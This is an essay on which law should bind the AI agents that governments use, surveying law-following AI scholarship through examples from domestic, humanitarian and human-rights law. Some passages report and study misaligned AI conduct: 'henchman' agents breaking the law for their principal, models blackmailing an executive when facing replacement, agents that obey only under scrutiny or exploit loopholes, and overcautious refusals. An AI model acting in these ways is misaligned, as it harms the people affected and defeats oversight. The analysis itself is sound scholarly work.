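# Which law should bind the AI systems that national governments use

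## What does it mean to bind a government's AI to a body of law?

Governments are starting to hand official work to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. They might pick tax returns for audit, apply for search warrants, decide benefit claims or help run a cyber operation. A human official who does this work is accountable under the law and sometimes has a duty to refuse an illegal order. Whether an AI agent would refuse such an order depends on how its designers built it.

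Some legal scholars therefore propose that governments use only AI agents designed to refuse illegal acts, at least in sensitive jobs. But an act can be illegal under several bodies of law. A state has statutes and usually a constitution. It has also joined treaties, including some on war and human rights, and is subject to a few international rules that no state may set aside. These bodies of law often forbid the same things, but where they differ, someone has to decide which of them the AI will check its actions against.

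### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the proposal. It defines an AI agent as a system that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer, as well as a human expert would. The paper concedes that legislation would need a looser definition, since an agent that could do most of those tasks would raise most of the same problems. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues did not think that any existing system met their definition, but systems have since come closer to it. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) already points to Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that does the work of skilled software engineers on its own.

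O'Keefe and colleagues take their terms from agency law. The principal is the person or body whose instructions the agent carries out, and a loyal agent consistently acts for the principal's benefit according to those instructions. Loyalty alone doesn't determine what the agent does when its principal orders a crime, or when a crime would be the easiest way to achieve an innocent goal. A law-following AI serves its principal but refuses illegal orders and illegal means, whereas an "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that serves the principal.

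An AI henchman obeys the law only when getting caught would hurt its principal more than the offence would help, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. The paper still expects buyers to want such agents, because every legal constraint makes the principal's goals harder to achieve.

They themselves ask for less than the name suggests. They do not insist that an AI obey every law perfectly, and they are open to letting it take some legal risk where the law is unclear. They also do not want engineers to translate statutes into program code, which is how earlier scholars tended to imagine the task. Language models can read laws as legislators wrote them, so developers could train an agent to comply with law in general and to look up the rules that apply.

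### Why government comes first

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that agents used for surveillance, investigation, prosecution, policing and imprisonment must be law-following, but leaves open whether private users' agents must be too. The main reason it gives is that punishment after the fact works badly against governments. Immunity doctrines block many lawsuits, and when a suit against an official succeeds, the state often pays the damages on the official's behalf. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) adds that criminal abuses may be pardoned and that the state has far more money to spend in court.

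A human subordinate who carries out a criminal order can go to prison even if the person who gave it does not, and that deters some lawbreaking. An AI agent has no reputation to lose and no fear of prison, lawsuits or congressional hearings, and it has no conscience unless someone builds one in. A loyal agent's only built-in reason to obey the law is to keep its principal out of trouble, which is a weak reason when the principal has immunity.

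One example in the 2025 article uses American law. A prisoner needs a daily medicine for a month to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to make the prison pharmacy stop the doses. The prisoner cannot sue the state, which has sovereign immunity under its own law. He can sue the warden under a federal civil-rights statute, Section 1983, because withholding treatment in this way violates the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, and the state will probably pay on the warden's behalf. If an AI agent forged the note instead, the prisoner would suffer the same injury but have nobody to sue. Section 1983 allows suits only against a "person", so he would have no claim against the AI. No official would be liable, so the state would have nothing to indemnify. The forged note deceived the medical staff, so he would have no claim against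 them either.

The example depends on peculiarities of American law, and a legislature could close this particular gap by letting victims sue the government directly for what its AI agents do, a remedy that O'Keefe and colleagues themselves suggest. The point about fear applies more broadly, to any country where officials obey the law partly because they personally have something to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues' most extreme example is an elected leader who wants to become a dictator. Such a leader needs soldiers, police and clerks to go along, and some of them may refuse, but loyal AI henchmen would remove that obstacle.

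The workshop brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge in August 2025. Participants disagreed about whether liability could discipline private companies that deploy AI agents, but few disputed the argument that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

A government could also avoid the problem by keeping AI agents out of such work altogether. The paper takes no strong position against a ban but gives reasons to doubt that one would be wise. Citizens would miss out on faster services, rival states might use AI agents anyway, and officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise private firms' AI systems.

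### Three meanings of "bound by law"

The phrase "an AI bound by law" can mean three things, and arguments about government AI often slide from one to another.

Binding a government's AI to a body of law can mean that the state's legal obligations cover whatever it does with the AI. States already have such obligations. A government that detains someone unlawfully has broken the law whether a clerk or a computer drew up the order. But these obligations seldom specify what engineers should build. According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, the law of armed conflict mainly regulates how states use weapons, and only in exceptional cases regulates how they design them. Biological weapons are one exception, because nobody can use them in a way that spares civilians.

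A second meaning is that the AI itself owes legal duties, which it currently does not. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan compare "AIs should follow the law" with "cows should follow the law", which is empty because no law applies to cows. They want legislatures to change this by making AI agents "legal actors", their new category for entities that have duties but not necessarily rights. They justify this by arguing that an AI agent can read a rule and adjust its conduct, which tools normally cannot do. If a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, they would see nothing strange in requiring it to do so.

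Workshop participants raised two objections to this idea. Some feared that duties for AI would draw attention away from the companies that build it. Others thought duties without rights would be unworkable, because a fair hearing on whether an AI broke the law might require giving it counsel, an appeal and some defences. The workshop report partly accepts the second objection.

The remaining meaning, which matters most for design, is that developers can build an AI agent to check its actions against a chosen body of law, the designated law, and to refuse any that would breach it. This does not require the AI to have legal duties of its own. According to Kolt, lawmakers can adapt legal concepts so that AI agents formally have duties, or designers can make agents avoid any conduct that would be a legal wrong if a human did it. California and New York already use this comparison with human conduct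 in statutes on advanced AI models, which refer to conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states' agents refuse actions that would breach a chosen treaty, and it also does not require the AI to have legal duties.

The designated law can differ from the law that binds the state. Suppose a country has ratified the United Nations Convention against Torture, which forbids sending people to a state where they would be in danger of torture. Neither its statutes nor its constitution contains that ban, and one statute lets the interior minister deport a certain man to a state where he would be in such danger. The ministry tells its AI agent to arrange the flight. If the designers chose only the country's statutes and constitution as the designated law, the agent books the flight as designed, and the state breaches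 the Convention. If they included the Convention, the agent refuses. The state has the same obligations in both cases, and the AI owes no legal duty to anyone in either. The designers could even have designated a treaty that the country never joined.

Designating a law still leaves difficulties in applying human rules to a machine. Many offences require a mental state, such as intent or knowledge, and philosophers dispute whether an AI has any. O'Keefe and colleagues offer several ways around this. A court or tester could infer intent from outward signs, such as the instructions the agent received or the reasoning it wrote out before acting. For some purposes, they could ignore the mental element and ask only whether the agent did what the law forbids. For example, an agent that never makes false statements to obtain money complies with the law on deceptive business practices, whether or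 not it has mental states.

### The candidate bodies of law

The candidates for designated law come from two legal orders. A legal order is a system of law with its own sources, ranking of rules and bodies that interpret them.

Domestic law is one such order, and statute and constitution are ranks within it. Legislatures pass statutes, ministries issue regulations under them, and in most countries a constitution stands above both. Courts in many of those countries can refuse to apply a statute that conflicts with the constitution. Britain is an exception because it has no single written constitution and its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Designers who choose domestic law get this ranking with it. An AI built to follow statute alone would lack the check that the constitution places on the legislature.

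The other order is international law, which states make mainly through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Custom arises when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. It binds even states that never signed anything, except a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming. The United States, for instance, never ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that contains detailed rules on targeting in wars between states, but it accepts some of those rules as custom. An engineer can give an AI the text of a treaty, but has to work out the content of custom from evidence of what many governments do and why.

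Three parts of international law are serious candidates:

- International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight: whom they may attack, with what weapons, and how they must treat prisoners and the wounded.
- International human-rights law consists of the treaty and customary rules on how states must treat people, in peace and, with limits, in war. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 is a central example.
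- Peremptory norms, or *jus cogens*, are the few rules from which no state may depart even by treaty, among them the prohibitions of genocide and slavery.

They overlap. An army that tortures a prisoner of war violates all three at once.

States also differ in how international law enters their domestic law. Under dualism the two are separate legal systems, so a treaty has no force in domestic courts until the legislature adopts it. Britain ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1951, but British courts could not apply the Convention rights directly until the Human Rights Act 1998 took effect. Under monism a treaty can take effect at home without a further statute. The Dutch constitution also bars courts from applying a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone. Many states mix the two approaches. Under the US Constitution, treaties are part of the supreme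 law of the land, but American courts will not directly enforce those they classify as "non-self-executing" until Congress legislates. In all these systems the state remains bound internationally by the treaties it has ratified.

The instruction "obey domestic law" would bind two governments' AI agents to quite different amounts of international law. A Dutch agent would have to follow many treaty obligations along with the constitution, while a British agent would have to follow only those treaty obligations that Parliament has enacted.

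### Why intent is a poor standard for a state

Instead of binding an AI to a body of law, a government could have it do what the responsible people intend, which might seem simpler. Researchers call a system intent-aligned if it reliably acts as its principal intends. Developers cannot yet guarantee this, so an agent might break the law even when the official using it is scrupulous. Training an AI to follow the law faces the same technical problem, so this weakness is not a reason to prefer law over intent.

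The main problem with training an AI agent to do what its principal wants arises when the training succeeds. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an intent-aligned agent whose principal wants a henchman will be a henchman. Outsiders provide some protection when the principal is a private user, because the company that built the model can set limits the user cannot remove and the state can prosecute the user. A government, however, controls much of the system that would punish its own misuse of an agent. If it also develops the agent, no outside company sets limits, and the same officials write the orders and decide what the agent will refuse, so the standard that should restrain them amounts to their own wishes.

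A state also has no single intent. The legislature that passed a statute, the minister who dislikes it and the official using the AI may want different things, and a state uses law to settle whose wishes count. Where a private company supplies the model, the company's moral values could guide it instead, though O'Keefe and colleagues think democratically made law has a better claim to that role.

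The 2025 article still leaves the choice of law open. Its research agenda includes the question "Which laws should an LFAI [law-following AI] be required to follow?" The article offers only a few pointers: refraining from murder matters far more than refraining from jaywalking, government agents should follow the Constitution, obeying literally every law might be too burdensome, and AI agents will probably need some new laws of their own.

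The choice of law makes no difference in the article's starkest case, in which a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival, and they hack his campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. According to the article, this would be murder under an American statute and an unlawful attack on a civilian under the law of war, so an agent designed to follow either should refuse. In other cases, such as the deportation flight, the two bodies of law lead to different results. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest picking laws that protect the American legal order and "citizens' most basic interests", but this does not settle what an agent should check when the person at risk is a foreigner.

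## Is it enough for the AI to obey the state's own law?

The simplest choice of designated law for a government's AI agent is the law its human officials already follow. An American civil servant, for example, swears to support and defend the Constitution and learns the statutes that govern her agency. An AI agent that takes over her work could be held to the same rules.

### Why prefer law to a company's values?

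Supporters of this plan object to the alternative, which is to let the company that builds the model decide what it refuses. In early 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people and misjudged the result, but many critics concluded that its employees had built their own politics into the product. O'Keefe and colleagues think this kind of worry is reasonable because AI developers are a tiny and unrepresentative group. They prefer law because elected legislatures make it, lawyers agree on where to find it, its rules are more definite than moral maxims, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning.

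The case for holding a government's AI to the state's own law rests mostly on legitimacy. O'Keefe and colleagues treat an American statute as a sign of broad agreement because it must pass two chambers with different electorates, and judges can then test it against the Constitution. They do not claim that law is morally perfect, or that it should be an AI's only constraint. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) points out that governments routinely deploy algorithmic systems that no legislature has authorised. An AI agent may therefore be bound by a democratic statute even though its deployment was never democratically approved.

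*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) also limits the legitimacy claim to democracies under the rule of law. Apartheid South Africa had a parliament, a published statute book and working courts, but it denied most of its people the vote. Its pass laws set out which Black South Africans could stay in a city for more than 72 hours. An AI agent enforcing those laws would have had authoritative sources, precise rules and judges to resolve doubts, which would only have made it better at oppressing people.

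A reader's comment under *Law-Following AI 3*, an early post by O'Keefe, makes the same objection more starkly, saying that a law-following AI in the 1940s would have handed any Jews it found to the Nazis. Kolt and colleagues answer that a robustly aligned AI clearly would not comply with laws that support genocide or slavery. That seems right, but the AI would need some standard other than domestic law to know which statutes to reject. Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights as one such standard. They also warn that an AI that obeys only the laws it likes would undermine the equal application of law. They leave milder cases open, such as a tax that mainly hurts a minority with too little political power to change it.

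The claim that law is precise is truer of some laws than others. A statute that sets a tax rate is precise, but the rules that restrain governments tend to be broad, like the ban on "unreasonable searches" in the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, and the police used a warrant to get location records from Google for phones that had been nearby. Whether this counted as a search remained in dispute for seven years, during which a police AI agent would have had to guess. In June 2026 a divided Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that it was a search, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*.

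O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent in doubt about the law could predict how a court would rule, as American federal judges sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would read state law. The agent would have to predict honestly, without counting on bribed judges, hidden evidence or a presidential pardon. They admit that the method fails for the many rules that bind the executive but are unlikely ever to reach a court. They also warn against relying too much on courts. If one district judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following AI, she would face enormous pressure, and any eccentric view she held would affect all those systems at once. They suggest giving such disputes first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

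Where courts are not independent, an agent that predicts their rulings is in effect predicting what the ruler will accept. The Soviet constitution of 1936 allowed arrests only by decision of a court or with a prosecutor's approval. An agent that followed this text might have refused to carry out some of the arrests of the next two years, while one that predicted what Soviet judges would accept would have gone ahead. A dictatorship's own law can therefore still restrain it a little, but only if the agent interprets the law independently of the people who control the courts, and a dictatorship is unlikely to build such an agent.

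### Which domestic laws?

Even in a democracy, domestic law covers everything from murder to parking permits. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that an AI agent should have to obey all of it. They give priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence).

This core would stop an agent from killing, stealing or jailing people without trial, but it leaves out much of the law that governments break. From 2015, for example, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used an automated system to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and treated any mismatch with the person's reported income as a sign of overpayment. Many claimants had irregular work, so the averages were wrong. The government unlawfully claimed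 at least A$1.7 billion from some 433,000 people. The scheme's main legal defect was a breach of ordinary social-security law, which did not allow officials to establish a debt by averaging. An agent that checked only for crimes, constitutional breaches and basic torts would probably have sent out the debt notices.

A private person may do whatever the law does not forbid, but an official usually needs a law that permits the act. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this principle, writing that officials act legitimately only under powers the people have granted through law. The principle suggests a different core set of laws for a government's AI agent. Besides the gravest prohibitions, the agent should know the statutes that give its agency power and the procedures those statutes require, such as notice, a hearing and a right of appeal. For an agent that handles benefits, these statutes and procedures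 matter more than most of the criminal code.

The opposite plan, obedience to every statute, raises the problem of perfect enforcement. Legislatures write many rules assuming that people will sometimes break them and that officials will often overlook it. According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. The report also discusses the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection regulation, which regulators enforce selectively. If automated systems monitored the whole internet for breaches, rules that now rarely matter would have effects that legislators never intended. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that will not exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency.

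This worry is strongest when an agent enforces the law against the public. A benefits agent that stops payments to everyone who reports a change of address a day late may be following the statute to the letter, but the legislators who passed it would probably be appalled. The worry is weaker when the law restrains the agent itself, since few people would complain that a police agent got a warrant every time it needed one. A law-following AI has to refuse to act illegally, but that does not oblige it to punish every illegal act by others. The law also already allows some exceptions, including defences of necessity that can excuse speeding to a hospital.

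There are still reasons to let an agent take some legal risk. O'Keefe and colleagues note that it is often hard to predict how a law applies, and that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. An agent that refuses whenever it is in doubt could also break the law by refusing. The workshop report describes a hypothetical agent that has learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, and so turns down a man's request that it would have granted to a woman, which may be illegal discrimination.

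### Hernandez Delgado's critique

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that law has a democratic appeal that a company's values lack, but doubts that it can do what O'Keefe and colleagues want from it. She argues that laws lag behind social change and can carry the biases of dominant groups. AI systems also work across borders, where several legal systems may apply and conflict.

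The best reply to the objection that laws can be outdated or biased is that a company's rules for its model can be too, and the public has no vote on them. Kolt and colleagues add that law has procedures for amendment, so an agent that looks up the current law will follow a reform without needing to be redesigned. But this doesn't help the people a bad law harms before it is reformed, and it doesn't resolve conflicts between legal systems.

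Her next objection is a dilemma about the letter and the spirit of the law. Suppose a statute requires a hearing before an agency ends someone's disability benefit, and officials tell an AI agent to cut spending. An agent that follows only the letter might "pause" the benefit indefinitely, since the statute doesn't mention pauses. Hernandez Delgado expects capable agents to look for such gaps. An agent that follows the spirit would see that the pause defeats the purpose of the hearing. But she argues that working out a law's purpose takes moral and social judgment, so the agent would again be relying on contested values, which following the law was supposed to avoid.

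Kolt and colleagues respond to the same difficulty by asking for agents that use accepted methods of legal interpretation. A judge who looks for a statute's purpose consults its text, its history and earlier cases, and she may reach a result she dislikes. In the benefits case, an agent can see that the legislature wanted people to be heard before they lose their income, without having its own view of how generous benefits should be. I don't think this approach collapses into value alignment, though the reply is weaker for clauses such as "cruel and unusual punishments", where judges disagree partly on moral grounds. The workshop report concedes that somebody has to decide whether an agent reads laws by their wording or by their purpose.

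Hernandez Delgado's remaining objection, a technical one, is that an agent might obey the law only when it expects scrutiny. She cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic that placed 16 models in simulated companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with the company's goals, every major model tested did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive. Direct instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not end it. She therefore wants benchmarks that test whether an agent obeys the law under pressure and over long tasks, along with monitoring after deployment.

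This is a good objection to trusting a law-following AI because it passed one test before deployment. It has little bearing on which law to choose, because an agent that fakes obedience to a constitution could also fake obedience to a treaty or to its maker's values. Hernandez Delgado herself says the difficulty is not unique to law. She objects that O'Keefe and colleagues call law a tractable target without showing that it is any easier to instil. They do argue that people can agree more easily on whether a legal answer is correct than on whether an ethical one is. That would help with testing an agent, but it would not make the agent behave the same way after the test.

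### May an AI refuse to apply an unconstitutional statute?

An agent that follows domestic law also needs a rule for conflicts within that law. If an official's order breaches the constitution and no statute requires it, the agent can refuse. The choice is much harder when the agent judges a statute unconstitutional but no court has yet ruled on it.

In the United States, any court may decline to apply a statute that it finds unconstitutional. Officials have less freedom to do so. Presidents have claimed a power to disregard such statutes, often on the advice of Justice Department lawyers, but the extent of this power is disputed. In February 2004, officials in San Francisco began marrying same-sex couples because they believed that California's ban violated the state constitution. The California Supreme Court ruled that August that they had no authority to act on this belief before a court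 had confirmed it, and it voided about 4,000 marriages. Four years later, the same court held that the ban did violate the state constitution and struck it down.

In Germany, a judge who considers a statute unconstitutional must suspend the case and refer the question to the Federal Constitutional Court for a decision. Civil servants who think an order is unlawful must raise the objection with their superior and, if the superior insists, with the next superior up. If that person confirms the order, they must carry it out but are no longer personally responsible for it. They must still refuse if the act would violate human dignity or if they can recognise it as a crime or regulatory offence.

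In the United Kingdom, where Parliament is sovereign, higher courts can declare an Act incompatible with the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Act stays in force until Parliament or, in some cases, a minister changes it. An agent that refused to apply the Act would therefore be breaking domestic law. However, the UK Supreme Court held in 2019 that public authorities must disregard a regulation made by ministers under an Act if applying it would breach a Convention right, unless an Act requires the breach. A British agent would have to distinguish Acts from regulations before deciding whether to refuse.

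None of the three systems gives an ordinary official a general power to set aside a statute on her own judgment, and the reasons for withholding it apply more strongly to an AI. A clerk who refuses to apply a statute affects the people at her counter, but if the same model works in every office, its refusal suspends the statute across the whole country, perhaps overnight and without anyone having argued the other side. Whoever trained the model would then hold a power that Germany reserves for one court and that nobody in Britain has over an Act of Parliament. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that an agent reasoning from first principles might reach radically unorthodox legal conclusions and could destabilise the legal order by acting on them.

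Always applying the statute until a court rules can cause irreversible harm. A court can order a tax refund years later, but it may be unable to bring back someone the government has deported to a dangerous country. The German procedure for civil servants seems to me the best starting point. The agent would report its objection to a human superior and hold off in the meantime if the harm would be irreversible and the delay tolerable. It would refuse only if a court had already ruled against the statute or an essentially identical one, or if the act was an obvious crime.

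A government can also keep applying a statute while helping a court to rule on it. In 2011 the Obama administration concluded that the federal law denying recognition to same-sex marriages was unconstitutional. It told the courts so but kept applying the law, and withheld a $363,053 estate-tax refund from a widow, Edith Windsor. Her case went to the Supreme Court, which struck down the provision in 2013. If an AI agent had quietly paid the refund, Windsor would have had no case to bring, and other couples would have had to wait for another case.

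### Constitutional rights at the border

Including the constitution in the designated law does not settle whom the constitution protects. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), American drug agents had searched a Mexican suspect's homes in Mexico without an American warrant while he was in custody in the United States. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply, because he was a foreigner without a sufficient connection to the United States and the property was abroad.

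The German Federal Constitutional Court took a very different view in May 2020, holding that German authorities must respect fundamental rights wherever they act. Journalists, most of them working abroad, and the organisation Reporters Without Borders had challenged the foreign intelligence service's power to intercept communications between foreigners in other countries. Under the ruling, foreigners abroad could rely at least on press freedom and the privacy of telecommunications against German surveillance. The court allowed such surveillance to continue but required narrower powers, special protection for journalists' sources and independent oversight. It gave parliament until the end of 2021 to rewrite the law.

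Suppose an American and a German intelligence agency each tell an AI agent to intercept a Kenyan journalist's emails in Nairobi. An agent that follows American law would probably find no constitutional obstacle and would turn to statutes such as Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies target foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. An agent that follows German law has to check the journalist's constitutional rights and the safeguards that Germany's constitutional court demanded. Both agents obey their own state's law, but they give the journalist quite different protection.

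The American approach gives foreigners some protection. For example, a federal statute makes it a crime for an American official to torture anyone abroad, and an agent that follows domestic law would have to respect it. But the approach doesn't always protect citizens, since surveillance of a foreigner also picks up messages from Americans who write to her. Goitein (2026) argues in *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* that Section 702 has for too long let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans. Designers could tell an American agent to treat everyone as a citizen, but that rule would be stricter than domestic law.

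### When no statute forbids it

Domestic law can also fail to protect a country's own citizens. Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers buy and resell these records. A US agency can therefore buy location data that it would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it bought such data and did not believe it needed a warrant. It said its staff had received permission five times in two and a half years to search the records of phones inside the United States.

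A 1986 federal law restricts phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government, but it does not cover brokers who get their data from apps. The House passed a bill in 2024 to require a warrant when the government buys data from these brokers, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025, Montana restricted such purchases by its own state and local authorities.

The Fourth Amendment may fill the gap, but the Supreme Court has not held that it does. The Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone company. *Chatrie* extended this to a few hours of data from a technology company, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). According to a passage quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United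 States* (2026), the intrusion occurs when the police "demand" the information, which an agency that buys records on the open market does not do. But the Court also said that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location records, and that expectation does not obviously disappear when somebody offers the records for sale.

Reformers want Congress to act without waiting for the Court to decide. After the ruling, Don Bell of the Constitution Project told CyberScoop that Congress needed to outlaw purchases without a warrant. In November, Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, was still calling on Congress to make federal police disclose what data they buy and how they use it.

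An agency might tell its AI agent to buy a year of location data for a whole city and list whom each resident regularly meets. AI agents could do this for everyone, not just the few suspects that human analysts could cover. The agent would find no federal statute that clearly requires a warrant for the purchase, and it would have to guess what the Constitution requires. If its designers told it to refuse only clear violations, it would probably place the order, and a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of the model would arguably permit this. It might decline if they told it to avoid serious legal risk, although no court has held such a purchase illegal.

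## What would humanitarian and human-rights law require of the AI?

American statutes may let an agency buy a year of location data for a whole city, but an AI agent that also followed human-rights law would have to check whether the purchase was reasonable. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992. Article 17 forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with privacy, and the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, reads this to cover interference that is unreasonable in the circumstances, even if domestic law permits it. If the AI adopted this reading, it would refuse unless the agency gave a good reason for wanting everybody's movements.

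If the government then asks the agent to find one man in that data so the air force can kill him, international humanitarian law may also apply. It sometimes permits what human-rights law forbids.

### When each body of law applies

Human-rights law applies all the time. In an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, a state may suspend some of its obligations under the Covenant, such as those on free movement, but never the right to life or the ban on torture.

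Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. Fighting between two states counts, even if neither has declared war. For fighting that involves armed groups, lawyers usually start from a 1995 decision of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which required "protracted armed violence" and some organisation on each side, so a riot does not qualify.

An agent that audits tax returns will never need humanitarian law, but a military agent has to work out whether there is an armed conflict to know whether that law applies. Governments have a stake in the answer. In September 2025 the US military began attacking boats in the Caribbean that it suspected of carrying drugs, and it said the first strike killed eleven people. The administration told Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Many legal scholars disagreed, and Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for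 Human Rights, said the strikes violated human-rights law. If an AI agent accepts its principal's claim that there is a war, the principal can loosen the agent's rules by making that claim. Designers who include humanitarian law in the designated law therefore also have to decide whether the agent judges for itself if there is an armed conflict or relies on someone outside the chain of command.

### What humanitarian law demands

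The principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions govern attacks. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, spells them out. Their core is also part of customary law and applies in civil wars as well.

Distinction means that a party may attack only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a school can qualify by its use, for example if troops are firing from it. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Fighters gain protection once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the Protocol requires the attacker to treat that person as one.

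An agent can't apply these rules by recognising shapes in a video. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding his goats or a soldier trying to surrender. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that states often consider the conduct that counts as direct participation "undefined and largely undefinable".

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Software can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but no treaty sets how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, and the military value of a target such as a bridge changes during a campaign. Designers who allowed an agent five civilian deaths per ammunition depot would be using a limit they had made up themselves.

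Article 57 of the Protocol requires an attacker to take precautions before and during an attack. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. The attacker must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. An AI could do some of this better than people, because it can keep checking until the last moment. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, argued in 2021 that future commanders will have to use such systems to satisfy the duty, in which case humanitarian law would eventually require AI as well as restrict it.

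The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) reports a prevailing consensus among states that existing law applies to military AI. The same three principles apply whether a person or an AI system carries out the attack. But the article adds that systems based on machine learning may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings, so a state can accept the rules and still not know whether its system will follow them.

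### What human-rights law demands

Human-rights law lets a state limit many rights if the limit passes three tests. Legality requires a clear and public law that authorises the measure. Necessity requires that nothing milder would achieve the same legitimate aim. Proportionality requires that the harm to the person is not excessive relative to that aim. An AI agent asked to tap a phone would look for a statute that allows this kind of interception, consider less intrusive ways to get the information, and check that the suspected offence is serious enough. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, cannot be limited for any aim.

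The tests are strictest when the state kills. The Covenant forbids arbitrary killing, and UN principles adopted in 1990 allow police to use lethal force intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

A state can also violate the right to life through bad planning. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army who they believed were about to set off a car bomb. The three were unarmed, and the car contained no bomb. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot. It still held, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, because the authorities had decided not to stop the suspects at the border and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. An AI agent that follows human-rights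 law would therefore need to be careful even when it only helps plan an operation. For example, if it wrote the soldiers' briefing, it would have to make clear which statements were guesses.

"Proportionality" has a different meaning in each body of law. Humanitarian law requires weighing harm to bystanders against military advantage, and the death of the enemy fighter does not count as harm. Human-rights law does count harm to the target, and requires weighing it against the threat he poses. An AI agent that confused the two could misjudge whether a use of force is lawful.

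### A suspected fighter asleep at home

Suppose a government is fighting an organised armed group within its own borders. An intelligence file lists a man as the commander of one of the group's units. He is unarmed and asleep at home, in a town the government controls. His brother, a civilian, is asleep in the next room. A police station is ten minutes away. An officer tells an AI agent to arrange a drone strike on the house.

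Under humanitarian law, the usual view is that a member of an armed group with a continuing combat role is a lawful target at any time, even when asleep. The agent would have to verify the man's identity and his combat role, since someone who only raises money for the group is normally a civilian. It would also have to weigh the brother's probable death against the military advantage of killing the commander, and consider waiting until the commander is alone on the road. If the strike passes these checks, the agent may arrange it.

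Lawyers disagree about whether the army must try to capture him first. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop humanitarian law, said in its 2009 guidance that attackers should use no more force than necessary. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that the army must not kill a civilian who is taking part in hostilities if it can use less harmful means, such as arrest. The United States does not recognise a general duty to capture.

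Under human-rights law, the agent refuses to carry out the strike. The sleeping commander is not about to kill anyone, and the police can arrest him. His past attacks are a reason to put him on trial. The brother's presence makes the strike worse, but the strike would be unlawful even if the commander lived alone.

Small changes to the facts can remove the difference. If the commander is driving a truck bomb towards a market and nobody can stop him any other way, both bodies of law allow soldiers to shoot him. If he walks out with his hands up, both forbid it. If the file names the wrong man, humanitarian law protects him only if somebody notices a reason for doubt, whereas an arrest would give him a chance to explain who he is.

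### Which of the two governs a killing in war?

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered this in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Some states had argued that using such weapons would violate the right to life, while others replied that the Covenant was meant for peacetime. The Court held that the Covenant still applies in war and that its ban on arbitrary killing covers hostilities. But whether such a killing is arbitrary depends on humanitarian law, which the Court called the *lex specialis*, meaning the more specific law that takes precedence over a general one.

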